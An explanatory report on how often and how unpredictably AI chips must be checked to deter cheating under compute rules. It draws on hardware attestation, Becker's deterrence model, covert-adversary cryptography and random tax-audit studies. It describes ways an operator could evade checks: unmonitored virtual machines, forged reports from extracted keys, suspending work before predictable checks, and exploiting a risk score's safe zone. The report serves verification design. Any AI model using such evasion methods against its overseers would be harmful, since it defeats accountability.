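# How Often and How Unpredictably AI Chips Must Be Checked to Deter Cheating

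## What an attestation shows and when the risk of being caught deters

Attestation is a procedure in which a computer chip signs a report with a secret key and gives it to a distant party as evidence of which chip it is, what software it has loaded and, in some designs, where it is. Cloud companies already use attestation to assure customers that a rented machine is running the software they expect. Policy researchers have suggested that a regulator, or the other side of a treaty, might use it to check what the owners of AI chips (the specialised processors that train and run AI models) are doing with them.

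Checks of that kind barely exist today. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. Yet *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that European, American and British policy had all relied on figures that developers report about themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them. Signed reports from the chips could narrow that gap, but only if someone requests them at useful moments and a bad report has consequences. Tax offices, pollution regulators and nuclear inspectors have long had to decide how often to check, how unpredictably, and with what penalty.

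The verifier is the party that checks compliance, and the prover is the party that has to show it, usually the company or government that operates the chips.

### From challenge to reply

*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes the basic design. It is a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body behind most internet standards. The verifier can send the device an unpredictable number, called a nonce. The device puts the nonce into its report, signs the report and sends it back. If the nonce in the reply matches, the verifier knows that the device signed the report after the nonce was sent. Without a nonce or some other proof of when the report was signed, such as a trustworthy clock, a prover could record one good reply in January and replay it all year.

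*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest public account of how attestation works on a real AI chip, Nvidia's H100. Nvidia fuses a unique identity key into each chip at the factory and issues a certificate for that key. When the chip starts up, it takes fingerprints of its own firmware and settings. Each fingerprint is a cryptographic hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters the underlying code. The chip derives another key, for signing reports, from some of these fingerprints and the security fuses set at manufacture. It uses its identity key to certify this signing key.

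The verifier then follows a chain of five certificates from the chip up to Nvidia's root certificate, using its own stored copy of the root so that a corrupted driver cannot substitute a false one. It checks with an Nvidia service whether any certificate has been revoked. Next, it checks the signature on the report, which holds 64 measurement records, and compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia publishes. If any measurement does not match, the verifier concludes that the chip is not in an expected state. Nvidia now supplies tools for attesting its chips both inside and outside confidential-computing mode, the setting that isolates a customer's work from the machine's operator.

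### What a valid reply leaves open

If every check passes, the verifier has learned that, at some point after the challenge, a chip holding a key certified by Nvidia signed a statement that it had loaded known firmware in a known configuration. This is useful, but it falls far short of showing that the data centre is obeying the rules.

One gap is that attestation alone gives the verifier no information about a device between reports. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a device's state can change immediately after it produces a report, and that no method of dating reports removes this problem. The measurements may also be older than the signature, because a device may take them at start-up, store them, and sign them much later when a challenge arrives. The nonce shows that the signature was made after the challenge, but the verifier must rely on the signing component to report the age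 of the measurements accurately.

An attestation also may not cover all the work running when it is signed. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes what it calls a gaping hole in the use of trusted execution environments, the sealed regions of a processor that make attestation possible. An operator can run an approved program in one virtual machine (a software-made computer inside the physical one), collect valid attestations for it, and start a second virtual machine with no monitoring. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, and the operator diverts 1% of the capacity. The hidden work would reach 10^24 operations, the strict limit in a treaty proposed by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in about 116 days, and every report from the approved machines could be valid during that time.

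A verifier cannot send a nonce to a chip it does not know about, so such chips go unchecked. Ansari therefore lists a registry that would track each advanced chip from factory to destruction, and rates it as achievable in the near term.

The risk of tampering is harder to assess. Nvidia built its system to protect a cloud customer from a dishonest host, and Gu and colleagues report that its threat model excludes advanced physical attacks, such as opening the chip package and probing the links to its memory, as highly impractical. That may be reasonable when the suspect is a rogue administrator, but under a treaty the suspect could be a government that owns the building and has years to work on the chips. Gloria Z regards some physical methods of extracting keys as relatively easy for such an opponent. Anyone who obtains a signing key can forge reports, and anyone who controls the manufacturer's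 certificates could produce valid reports for a chip that does not exist.

### Three kinds of check to schedule

Because of these gaps, a timetable has to cover more than attestation. A remote report requires only a message, a signature and a few comparisons, all automated, so a verifier could ask for reports very often.

Checks on declared work are more thorough. The prover declares what its chips have computed, and the verifier tests some of those declarations, for example by having a computation rerun and comparing the results. In one version that Ansari reviews, a developer periodically saves copies of a model during training so that a verifier can later rerun the training from one copy and check whether it produces the next. Ansari judges that these protocols still need research. They also take significant computing time, so nobody would rerun all the declared work.

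In a physical inspection, people enter the building to count chips, look for unregistered ones and examine enclosures for damage. Ansari rates this as possible now, with the drawback that visits take a great deal of labour and cannot be continuous. Inspectors also cannot tell what a server is computing by looking at it from the outside. But even hourly remote reports do not make up for leaving out inspections, because they will never find an unregistered chip in a warehouse.

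### The deterrence threshold

How much checking is enough? That depends on what the prover stands to win and lose, and the usual way of reasoning about it comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay that first appeared in 1968, dropped the search for what makes criminals different from other people. It assumed that a person commits an offence when the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. In Becker's notation the expected utility of an offence is

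EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where p is the probability of conviction, Y the income from the offence, f the punishment expressed in money, and U the worth that the offender attaches to each outcome.

The simplest case is a risk-neutral prover, which cares only about its average result in money. Let compliance be worth zero, G be the gain from cheating, and F be the penalty. Let p be the detection probability, the chance that the verifier catches a given violation at some point while it lasts, rather than in a single check.

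In Becker's formula the offender keeps the income even after conviction. Cheating then brings G if it succeeds and G − F if it fails, for an average of

(1 − p)G + p(G − F) = G − pF.

If a cheat keeps the gain G even when caught, the average result of cheating is G − pF, where p is the probability of detection and F is the penalty. This is negative when p is greater than G/F. If detection also takes the gain away, a cheat who is caught is left with −F, and the average becomes (1 − p)G − pF, which is negative when p is greater than G/(G + F). Each fraction is the deterrence threshold for its case, the detection probability above which cheating is no longer worthwhile.

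Take a forbidden training run worth 100 million dollars to a company, with a penalty of 300 million. If the company loses the gain on detection, the verifier needs a detection probability above 100/400, or 25%. If the company keeps it, the figure is 100/300, or about 33%. The difference looks modest at that level of penalty and becomes drastic at lower ones:

| Penalty F, for a gain of $100 million | Threshold if detection forfeits the gain | Threshold if the cheat keeps the gain |
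|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 67% | none: cheating pays even if detection is certain |
| $150 million | 40% | 67% |
| $300 million | 25% | 33% |
| $1 billion | 9% | 10% |

If a cheater keeps the gain from cheating and the penalty is smaller than that gain, even constant checking won't deter them, because they would still profit if they were certain to be caught.

Which formula describes AI chips matters a good deal, and it seems to depend on when the verifier detects cheating. A trained model is a file of numbers that its owner can copy in moments. If the verifier discovers a forbidden run after it has finished, the owner may already have stored the model elsewhere, and confiscating the chips does not bring it back. If the verifier catches the run halfway, the owner can keep only a half-trained model. *Timely inspection and deterrence*, a game theory paper on verifying formal agreements,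 models a similar deadline as a critical time, the longest interval within which inspectors must detect illegal activity if the agreement is to serve its purpose. Applying this idea to training runs is an inference, but it suggests using G/F as a working rule unless there is good reason to think that the verifier will detect the run before it is complete.

Becker's p is the probability of conviction, and a mismatch found by a verifier isn't enough to convict, because a faulty component or a software bug can also cause one. If only half of the violations that the verifier notices are penalized, it has to notice about 67% of all violations to meet a threshold of 33%.

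Deterrence also depends on the offender's attitude to risk. If a risk-neutral offender keeps the gain even when caught, only the product pF matters, so doubling the penalty F deters as much as doubling the probability p of being caught. Since inspectors cost money and raising a fine costs almost nothing, Becker showed that the cheapest policy against such offenders is to let p fall towards zero and make F enormous. The case for this policy is stronger if offenders dislike risk. Offenders who like risk respond more to a change in p than to a proportionate change in F, which Becker noted is consistent with what judges tend to report, that certainty of punishment deters more than severity. In practice, F is limited by what can be enforced. A company with assets of one billion dollars can pay only one billion of a ten-billion-dollar fine, and a penalty against a state may be only as large as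 other states are willing to impose. Whether people respond to the odds as the formula assumes is an empirical question, and some of the evidence comes from randomised tax audits.

### How repeated checks add up

A detection probability of 33% may sound demanding for a verifier whose individual checks usually miss. Repetition helps. Let d be the per-check sensitivity, the chance that one check made while a violation is under way reveals it. The violation escapes one check with probability 1 − d. It escapes n checks with probability (1 − d)^n, provided the checks are independent. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is therefore

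1 − (1 − d)^n.

When d is 5%, six checks give a 26% chance of catching the prover, which passes the 25% threshold in the 300-million-dollar example, and eight checks give just under 34%, which passes the one-third threshold. When d is 1%, the verifier needs 29 checks to pass the first threshold and 41 to pass the second. A d of 1% is plausible, because a flawless test of one randomly drawn chip would have that chance of detecting a prover who was misusing 100 chips out of 10,000.

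Only checks made during the violation count towards n, so n depends on how often checks happen. The hidden run in Gloria Z's example lasts about 116 days. Weekly checks with a sensitivity of 5% would fall within it at least 16 times, for a detection probability of 56%. Monthly checks with the same sensitivity would do so three or four times, for a probability of 14% to 19%, which is below both thresholds. The 5% is only an illustration, but the comparison shows that checking less often can remove deterrence even when each check is just as sensitive.

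The independence assumption matters a great deal here. It requires that a violation that has slipped past one check be no more likely than before to slip past the next. If the prover has stolen a signing key and can forge every report, the thousandth report is as worthless as the first. This is a shared failure, in which one weakness defeats every check of a kind at once. A prover that knows when the next check will happen can also evade it by suspending the forbidden work beforehand, which makes d zero for that check however good the test is.

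### The covert adversary

The analysis so far assumes an adversary that cares about being caught. Cryptographers used to design mainly against two other kinds. A semi-honest adversary follows the procedure but tries to learn more than it should from the messages it sees, while a malicious one may do anything. Defences against semi-honest adversaries are efficient but weak, and the stronger defences needed against malicious ones are often too inefficient to use.

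Aumann and Lindell (2009), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, put a third type between them, the covert adversary, which is willing to cheat but only if it expects not to be caught. They thought this described many business, financial, political and diplomatic settings, where honesty can't be assumed but companies and institutions cannot risk the embarrassment of being caught.

Under their definition, a protocol is secure against such a party if it detects any attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, called the deterrence factor. The protocol need not prevent cheating, and this weaker requirement allows it to run faster. Their protocol for two parties who compute something jointly from private data works much like an audit. One party prepares several encrypted copies of the computation, and the other opens all but one to check that they are correct. A party that corrupts a single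 copy escapes detection only if that copy is the one left unopened. With ℓ copies, and each private input bit split into m random pieces to block a further trick, the deterrence factor is (1 − 1/ℓ)(1 − 2^(1−m)). This is one half when ℓ and m are both three, and about nine tenths when both are ten.

Aumann and Lindell also considered whether a cheat who is caught keeps the gains. Under one of their definitions, a detected cheat still learns the other party's secrets, while under a stricter one it learns nothing. They compared the weaker version to letting a captured bank robber keep the money. A later paper, *Calling Out Cheaters*, strengthened the penalty instead. Under the original definition, the honest party knows that the other has cheated but cannot prove it to a judge. The newer protocol gives the honest party a certificate that it can publish and that a malicious party cannot forge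 to frame an innocent one. Its designers expected public humiliation or legal consequences to deter so much more strongly that even a small deterrence factor would be enough, which in Becker's terms means that raising F allowed them to accept a lower p.

The covert model fits a large AI company with customers, investors and operating licences to lose. It also fits a government that wants its treaty partners to keep restraining themselves, because exposure would free them to stop. It fits poorly for a smuggler working through a shell company, which can disappear once the chips arrive, leaving almost nothing to penalise. It does not fit a state that intends to leave an agreement openly.

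Whether an adversary is covert or overt affects what engineers should build. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose fitting AI chips with a monitoring processor inside a protective enclosure. They argue that against covert adversaries, the enclosure only needs to show signs of tampering, so that nobody could open large numbers of devices unnoticed, but that against overt ones it has to permanently disable the chip before the attacker gets past the controls. Ansari holds that visible evidence of tampering, on the model of nuclear inspections, is the right standard for governance hardware in general. That seems too broad, because such evidence is of little use against an adversary who has stopped hiding.

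An actor can also move from one category to another. A government might keep its cheating secret for years while it expects only an ordinary advantage from the forbidden model, then come to believe that finishing the model would settle a military or economic rivalry for good. Its gain G may then exceed any penalty F that other states can impose. If the government also gets to keep the model, the chance of detection needed to deter it, G/F, is above 100%, so no schedule of checks can deter it.

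## Random tax audits in Denmark, Britain, Norway and the United States

Becker's formula assumes that people weigh their chance of punishment against what they stand to gain. Some of the best evidence on whether they do comes from tax offices, which sometimes choose whom to audit at random. When the choice is random, a later difference between what audited and unaudited taxpayers report is an effect of the audit. Ordinary audits can't show this as clearly because most target suspicious returns, so comparing audited taxpayers with everyone else mixes up the effect of the audit with whatever raised the suspicion.

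### How much income to hide

Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo adapted Becker's reasoning to tax in *Income Tax Evasion* (1972), and economists who study audits still start from their model. A taxpayer with true income W chooses an amount X to declare and pays tax on it at rate t. With probability p the tax office investigates, discovers the whole truth and charges a higher rate, π, on every undeclared pound. The taxpayer picks X to maximise

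EU = (1 − p)U(W − tX) + pU(W − tX − π(W − X)).

Each hidden pound saves t if there is no investigation and costs π − t if there is one. Hiding even the first pound is therefore worthwhile unless p is at least t/π. This is the threshold G/(G + F) again, with t as the gain and π − t as the fine on top of the repaid tax. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2019) gives the maximum British penalty as 100% of the tax due, on top of the tax itself. At that maximum, π is 2t and the threshold is 50%.

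Below the threshold, the amount hidden depends on the taxpayer's attitude to risk. Suppose income is £100,000, the tax rate is 30% and the penalty rate is 60%. If U is the logarithm of the income left over, a common way to represent a moderate dislike of risk, maximising the formula gives hidden income of about £233,000 × (1 − 2p), capped at the full £100,000.

| Audit probability p | Income hidden, out of £100,000 | Fall in hidden income when p rises by 1% of its value |
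|---|---|---|
| 3% | £100,000 | none |
| 30% | £93,000 | 1.5% |
| 40% | £47,000 | 4% |
| 45% | £23,000 | 9% |
| 50% | £0 | nothing left to deter |

The last column gives the size of the deterrence elasticity, the percentage change in violations for a 1% change in the detection probability. (Economists define an elasticity for penalties in the same way.) In this model, raising the detection probability or the penalty never increases evasion, but the size of the response varies widely. It is zero when the probability is so low that the taxpayer hides everything, and large just below the threshold. An elasticity measured among taxpayers who face a 3% probability would therefore be a poor guide to chip operators who face 40%, even if both groups reasoned as Allingham and Sandmo supposed.

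Real audit odds are near the top of the table. *How long-lasting are the effects of audits?* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2015), an early draft of a British study, puts the yearly chance of a random audit at 0.03% and of a targeted one at 1.8%. The 2019 version, which covers slightly different years, has 0.04% and 2.8%. If these were the true odds of detection, we would expect nearly everyone who files a British return to hide as much as possible. Yet Advani and colleagues report that random audits found underpaid tax in only 36% of returns.

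### Income that someone else reports

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in Denmark on a representative sample of over 40,000 people who filed income tax returns. The Danish tax office thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the other half. The next year, it sent letters to randomly chosen members of both groups, telling some that they would certainly be audited and others that they had a one in two chance of an audit.

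The first round of audits showed that evasion depended on who reported the income. Danes understated their self-employment income by 14.9%, but their dividends by only 2.3% and their wages by 1.1%. Employers and financial firms report wages and dividends directly to the tax office, which can automatically compare those reports with the tax return. For this income, the chance of detection is high even without an audit, so the audit rate badly understates it. Past audits and threatening letters both raised self-reported income, but did not change income reported by third parties, where there was hardly any evasion to deter.

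In Britain, Advani and colleagues found that filers understated self-employment income by 26.1%, dividends by 5.2% and employment income by 3.5%, a similar ranking to Denmark's but at higher levels. Of the British filers with employment income, 28.5% had underreported it, against 2.6% in Denmark. Third-party reports were associated with smaller errors in Britain but did not predict whether someone had made an error. Part of the gap between the countries may arise because only about a third of British taxpayers have to submit a return, mostly people whose affairs are hard to tax automatically.

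Third parties also hold records that could be used to check on chips. The manufacturer knows how many it shipped to a customer, and the electricity company knows how much power a site draws. Routinely comparing these records with an operator's declarations might provide some of the protection against cheating that employers' reports provide for wages. This is an inference from tax, and it depends on the third party having little to gain from lying and on the record being relevant to the actual violation. An electricity company has fairly little to gain from lying, but its bills are only partly relevant, since they can show that the chips are working hard but not whether they are training a forbidden model. A chip seller that depends on one enormous customer might have a reason to lie.

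### The years after an audit

Britain's random audits also allow researchers to study how people behave in the years afterwards. The tax office randomly selected over 53,000 returns between the 1998/99 and 2008/09 tax years, though its overstretched local teams audited only about two-thirds of them. Advani and colleagues matched each selected taxpayer with six others who were eligible but not selected. The tax office told people that it was auditing them, but not whether it had chosen them at random.

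The average audit raised £826 directly. The audited taxpayers reported a further £1,230 of tax each over the next five years, about 1.5 times as much, and £1,530 over eight years. The effect peaked two years after the audited year and had almost disappeared by the eighth. It took two years to peak partly because many people had already filed their next return before they heard about the audit.

In the United States the effect appears to last longer. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2023) followed people for 14 years after random audits by the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The later increase in tax, discounted to its value at the time of the audit, was 3.2 times what the audit itself raised. DeBacker and colleagues had earlier found an American ratio of around 1.5 over five years, almost the same as the British one. The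 longer follow-up therefore probably explains much of the difference between 1.5 and 3.2.

These ratios measure specific deterrence, the effect of a check on the party checked. They cannot measure general deterrence, the effect that the risk of checks has on everyone, because the unaudited taxpayers in the comparison group face the same risk. If the threat of audit made everyone report honestly, audited and unaudited people would behave alike and the researchers would find no effect. General deterrence can therefore be very strong when the measured effect is small, and very weak when it is large.

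Even for the people audited, fear may not be the main reason for the change. Advani and colleagues consider three ways an audit could affect later reporting. If it raised the penalty people expected, the effect should be permanent. If it raised their expected odds of being audited, the effect should fade at the same pace for every kind of income. If it gave the tax office information, the effect should fade faster for income that fluctuates, because last year's true figure is a poor check on this year's return for such income.

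The data fit the third account best. The effect on reported pension income was still at 80% of its peak six years later, while reported self-employment income and dividends had returned to near the unaudited group's level within about three years. The estimates are noisy, so the researchers also compared different kinds of income within the same people. The effect lasted longer for the steadier kind in eight of ten pairings, a result they calculated had a 5.5% probability if steadiness made no difference. Only people whose returns had contained errors changed their reporting, whether or not they had received a penalty.

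If the same holds for data centres, a verifier could count chips much less often than it tests workloads, provided that it can track deliveries between counts. The number of chips in a hall, like a pension, changes slowly, so a thorough count limits what the operator can plausibly declare for a long time afterwards. The chips' workload is more like self-employment income, because the operator can change it in an afternoon.

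### Mistakes and deliberate evasion

Norway ran what was in effect a test of audits without penalties. Its tax office sends most people a pre-filled return, to which they can add claims under "Other deductions". Between 2009 and 2011 it audited every such claim above 50,000 kroner and a random sample of about a tenth of those between 5,000 and 50,000 kroner. *Do Audits Improve Future Tax Compliance in the Absence of Penalties?* (Hebous, Jia and colleagues, 2020) compared 3,476 randomly audited people with 26,775 who were not selected in the random draw.

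About 36% of the audited people had misreported their deductions, and the average correction was around 26,000 kroner, or $4,300. Less than 1% of those audited received a penalty, so someone who made a false claim faced almost nothing beyond the tax already owed and the bother of the audit. With F close to zero, the threshold G/(G + F) is close to 100%, and audits at these odds should have deterred nobody. But people whose claims failed the audit cut their deductions by 12% in the following year and still by 5% in the fifth year. People whose claims held up showed no significant change.

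Hebous and colleagues argue that the improvement came at least partly from people learning what they were not allowed to deduct. Those who had misreported were younger and poorer on average than those who had not, and less likely to be self-employed, which does not fit the usual profile of a tax evader. Kotsadam, Løyland and colleagues (2021) report in *Does perceived risk of future audits explain the behavioral effects* that a letter that only encouraged people to recheck their deductions also lowered the amounts claimed. An audit by post did too, and both effects carried over into the next year. The letter is imperfect evidence of learning, though, because even a friendly letter from the tax office reminds people that someone reads their returns.

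The British pattern might also arise because taxpayers learn from audits. Someone who learns how to report a fixed pension can get it right every year afterwards, while a self-employed person keeps facing new reporting questions. The different rates at which the effect fades therefore don't show whether the tax office or the taxpayer learned from the audit.

The most troubling result for deterring deliberate cheats also comes from Denmark. Christiansen (2024), in *Tax Audits*, studied over 17,000 random audits of self-employed people between 2006 and 2017. The auditors had rated the seriousness of each case of non-compliance, and Christiansen used those ratings to separate people who had made mistakes from people who had evaded tax on purpose. Over five years, the mistaken group paid extra tax worth 340% of the original correction. The deliberate group paid an extra 38% at first, which Christiansen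 attributes to tax rules that allow payments to be deferred, but the lasting effect was negligible.

Christiansen's division relies on the auditors' opinions. Auditors may assume that cooperative people were confused and hostile people cheated, and cooperative people may be more willing to improve for other reasons. This would exaggerate the difference between the groups, whereas random mislabelling would shrink it. Still, the difference is very large. A plausible reason is that deliberate evaders learn from an audit how good the auditors are and perhaps which tricks they miss.

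Concealing a training run is deliberate, but some violations of a chip agreement would be honest errors, such as moving a server between buildings without updating the register or miscounting the total number of operations. Inspections would probably reduce those errors a good deal. If chip owners resemble the Danish self-employed, however, deliberate violations could continue even as the error rate in declarations fell year after year, and a verifier could mistake that decline for success. To learn anything about deliberate cheating, the verifier would have to keep a separate count of violations that someone had tried to hide.

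### Letters that state the odds

Researchers can use letters to test how beliefs about audits affect evasion, without the other changes that an actual audit brings. In *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2023) worked with Uruguay's tax authority to send letters to 20,440 small and medium-sized firms, which together paid more than $200 million a year in taxes. Telling firms about audits reduced evasion, but firms that read about higher audit odds or heavier penalties responded hardly any more strongly than firms that read about lower odds or lighter penalties.

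Allingham and Sandmo's model explains only half of this result. When the odds of an audit are low, evaders in the model can ignore small differences in those odds, as in the first row of the table above. But the model doesn't explain why such firms would respond to the letter at all, unless the letter convinced them that the odds were much higher than they had believed.

In Denmark, by contrast, taxpayers responded more strongly to letters that stated a higher chance of an audit. The two results may not conflict. The Danish letters concerned an audit of the recipient's own coming return, and the stated chance was either 50% or 100%, both very high by the standards of tax enforcement. People may pay attention to a number when it is large and applies to them, but treat an ordinary audit rate as little more than a reminder.

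For chip rules, this would mean that announcing random checks could have some effect by itself, but raising the published odds from, say, 2% to 4% might add little. Relying on the announcement for long would also be risky, because a data centre's owner can find out how many inspections actually happen.

### An elasticity for planning

The random-audit experiments don't provide a deterrence elasticity that could be used to predict how much cheating would fall if checks were more frequent, because they vary who gets audited and leave the odds for the whole population unchanged. The British 1.5 and the American 3.2 are ratios between two sums of money rather than elasticities.

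Estimating an elasticity requires data in which the odds of an audit change, and this evidence is older and weaker. Advani and colleagues review several American studies that compare places or years with different audit rates. Tauchen and colleagues used a sample of about 50,000 returns from 1979 and found that a 10% rise in audits was associated with a 2.3% rise in reported income in their high-income group and no significant change in the other groups.

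That is an elasticity of reported income, and converting it into an elasticity of evasion requires knowing how much income people hide. Suppose they hide 20% and report 80%. A 10% rise in audits raises reported income by 2.3%, which is 1.84 percentage points of true income. Hidden income therefore falls from 20% to about 18.2% of true income, a drop of about 9%, so the elasticity of evasion is about −0.9. The same estimate implies an elasticity of about −2 if people hide 10% of their income and about −0.35 if they hide 40%, so it is compatible with both strong and weak deterrence.

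Dollar estimates of general deterrence vary just as widely. Tauchen and colleagues put it at over two dollars for each dollar that audits raise directly, while Plumley, using state-level data from 1982 to 1991, put it at about eleven. These estimates could easily be wrong, because states with different audit rates differ in many other ways. A tax office may also audit more heavily where it expects more evasion, which would make audits look less effective than they are.

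A later episode suggests that taxpayers respond only slightly to changes in the audit rate. The IRS cut its audit rate by 40% between the 2010 and 2014 tax years, and Boning and colleagues found that the revenue from each hour of auditing stayed about the same. If the cut had caused much more evasion, auditors should have found more per hour. However, Boning and colleagues did not set out to measure how the cut affected evasion, and many taxpayers may not have noticed it.

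The older American studies suggest that higher audit odds probably reduce evasion somewhat, but the Uruguayan letters suggest that the effect can be close to zero. No figure in this literature is reliable enough to use in setting a schedule for chip checks. The threshold calculation is a better basis for planning because, although it requires uncertain estimates of the gain, the penalty and the detection probability, it doesn't require a guess about how chip owners would respond to a small change in the odds.

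### How far chip owners resemble taxpayers

These experiments mostly covered households and small businesses. A company that owns a hundred thousand AI chips has lawyers, engineers and perhaps former inspectors on its staff, and the tax evidence is weakest for companies like that. Boning and colleagues found similar effects across most of the income range but could not estimate them precisely for the top 1%, and they left out audits by the IRS division that handles large businesses. Finnish firms reported over 10% more profit after an audit, and the increase lasted five years, according to *Risk-based tax audits increase tax revenue by changing firm behaviour*, a summary from VATT, Finland's institute for economic research. But the tax office had picked those firms because they looked risky, so the comparison is less reliable than one based on random audits. In a study that Hebous and colleagues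 cite, American corporations paid less tax immediately after an audit and only gradually paid more.

In an experiment in Minnesota, Slemrod and colleagues compared 1,724 randomly chosen taxpayers who received a letter threatening an audit with others who received no letter. Compared with those who got no letter, people on low and middle incomes who got one reported more tax on average, while people on high incomes reported less. According to Advani and colleagues, Slemrod's team concluded that high earners treated the threat as the start of a negotiation over what they owed. A chip operator with good lawyers might respond to notice of an inspection in the same way, disclosing as little as possible at first and the rest only under pressure.

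This suggests that Allingham and Sandmo's model, which describes ordinary taxpayers rather badly, may describe large chip owners better. A household seldom knows its odds of being audited, and a scare can keep it honest for years. A big company can pay someone to estimate the odds and will revise the estimate as it gains experience of the checks. It is prudent to assume that such a company will cheat if the real probability of detection falls below the threshold, and not to rely on any extra caution.

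Personal liability, however, may deter cheating at detection probabilities too low for a corporate fine to work, because the people in a company do not share its gains and losses equally. Dubin's study of American states from 1988 to 2001, also covered in the review by Advani and colleagues, found that prison and probation increased tax compliance more than fines did. If this carries over to AI chips, an engineer who risks prison may refuse to help with a hidden training run that would be profitable for the company even after a fine. Personal liability would be less effective against a government that orders its own staff to cheat.

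Tax agencies can rely on very low audit odds because they have so many filers, but a chip verifier could not. Britain can audit 0.03% of its self-assessment filers and still conduct thousands of random audits a year. If a treaty covered 50 large operators, the same odds would produce one audit about every 67 years. Serious cases are also scarce. Only 4% of the non-compliant British taxpayers owed more than £10,000, but they accounted for over 42% of the missing tax. With so few operators, a verifier would have to check every one of them repeatedly and choose the dates, buildings and chips at random.

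Random tax audits are also slow. In Britain, the average one ended 14.3 months after the taxpayer filed the return. A tax office can tolerate this delay because it can still collect the money with interest. But the hidden training run in Gloria Z's example takes 116 days, so by the time an audit at the British pace ended, the operator would have had the finished model for most of a year.

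## Targeted, conditional and shallow tax audits

Most random audits find nothing wrong, so they are an expensive way to catch cheats. Tax offices instead pick many cases by suspicion, and a growing number of offices use a risk score, which estimates how likely a return is to be wrong based on the return and the person's history. Audits chosen with a good score find more evasion per audit, but people rated as safe have hardly any chance of being audited, and some of them are cheating.

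### Norway's risk score

*Compliance effects of risk-based tax audits* (Løyland, Raaum and colleagues, 2019) describes how Norway's tax office used random audits one year and targeted audits the next on the same kind of taxpayer. The office identified about 310,000 people who had claimed large deductions in 2013 and audited a random 15,000 of them by post. About 20% of those audited had claimed something they were not entitled to. The office used the results to train a machine-learning model that scores people on about 50 characteristics. For the 2014 tax year, it audited everyone who scored above a cut-off, around 6,500 people.

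The score sorted people well. Among the randomly audited, auditors corrected only 5% of those who scored below 0.25 and more than 40% of those who scored above 0.75. (The score is meant to be a probability, but on these figures it works better as a ranking.)

The effect of targeted audits on later behaviour is hard to measure, because people with unusually large deductions one year tend to have ordinary ones the next. Average claims among the unaudited fell from about 49,000 kroner to 30,000 within two years. In a simple before-and-after comparison, a similar fall among the audited would have looked like an effect of the audits. For 2013, Løyland and colleagues used the random draw. For 2014 they used a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above the cut-off with people just below it. The two groups are nearly identical, except that the office audited only the first.

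The random audits reduced later deductions by about 6,700 kroner per person over four years. The reduction was close to 18,000 kroner among people with the highest scores and about zero among those with the lowest. The discontinuity method estimated a reduction of about 21,000 kroner over three years for people near the cut-off, so the two methods agree fairly well. The published version, *Evaluating compliance gains of expanding tax enforcement* (Løyland, Raaum and colleagues, 2024), estimates that the effect on later deductions is about the same size as the audit's direct correction.

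An audit by post cost the office only about 1,330 kroner. Løyland and colleagues calculated that audits would bring in more than they cost for anyone scoring above 0.2, but the office's cutoff was somewhere above 0.75. The targeting was therefore working, but the office audited far too few people to maximise revenue.

### Inspectors against an algorithm in Senegal

Human inspectors also target audits, using experience and gossip that aren't in any database. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which Senegal's tax inspectors chose about half of the year's audits and an algorithm chose most of the rest. The algorithm flagged discrepancies between a firm's tax return and outside records, such as customs data and government payments, and anomalies, such as a profit margin far below those of similar firms. The researchers set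 the weights for these warning signs by judgement, partly because Senegal had too few digitised audit results to train a model.

*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) found that tax inspectors selected audits better than an algorithm did. The algorithm's audits were 17 percentage points less likely to take place than the inspectors' and detected 47% less evasion. They were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption. The size of the gap in detected evasion is uncertain. An earlier abstract by Bachas and colleagues put it at 89%, while the 2022 draft, which used partial data, found similar evasion rates under both methods.

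The inspectors' effort may explain part of the result. They knew which cases they had chosen and received a share of the fines, so they had reason to work harder on the cases they thought most promising. Still, Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a machine-learning algorithm would have raised detected evasion only moderately. The draft results suggest that the algorithm was better than inspectors at finding evasion where outside records existed, but worse where there were none.

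Algorithms have done better elsewhere. The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* reports that a risk algorithm in Paraguay raised the share of inspected shipments with detected fraud from 18% to 73%, while cutting full inspections by about 70%. A verifier of AI chips would probably start out closer to Senegal's position than to Norway's, because it would have few past violations to learn from, though it might have some useful delivery and electricity records. That would be a reason to let experienced inspectors choose some of the visits.

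### The safe zone below the cut-off

People below a strict cut-off have no chance of being caught by that kind of audit, so it cannot deter them, however large the penalty. In Norway this group was large. If 20% of 310,000 people had made wrongful claims, that would be about 62,000 people, and 6,500 audits that found something half the time would catch about 5% of them.

Norwegians could not exploit this easily. Løyland and colleagues point out that the score combines too many characteristics for taxpayers to work out their own, and that the tax office sets the cut-off according to how many audits it can carry out. A chip operator may find it easier, because a company with 40 data centres can see which ones inspectors visit, vary what it declares about each, and look for a pattern. It could also hire someone who helped to design the score. Once it knows which features make a site look safe,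 it can put the forbidden work at sites that have them.

Random audits of low-scoring cases remove at least some of the protection that a low score gives cheats. They also keep the score accurate, because a tax office learns the truth only about the people it audits. Suppose the score rates restaurants as risky and dentists as safe. The office audits restaurants, finds evasion, and feeds the results back into the model, which reinforces the restaurants' high-risk rating. If dentists then start to cheat, the office misses it because it doesn't audit them, and their score stays low. The International Growth Centre recommends random audits to counter this bias.

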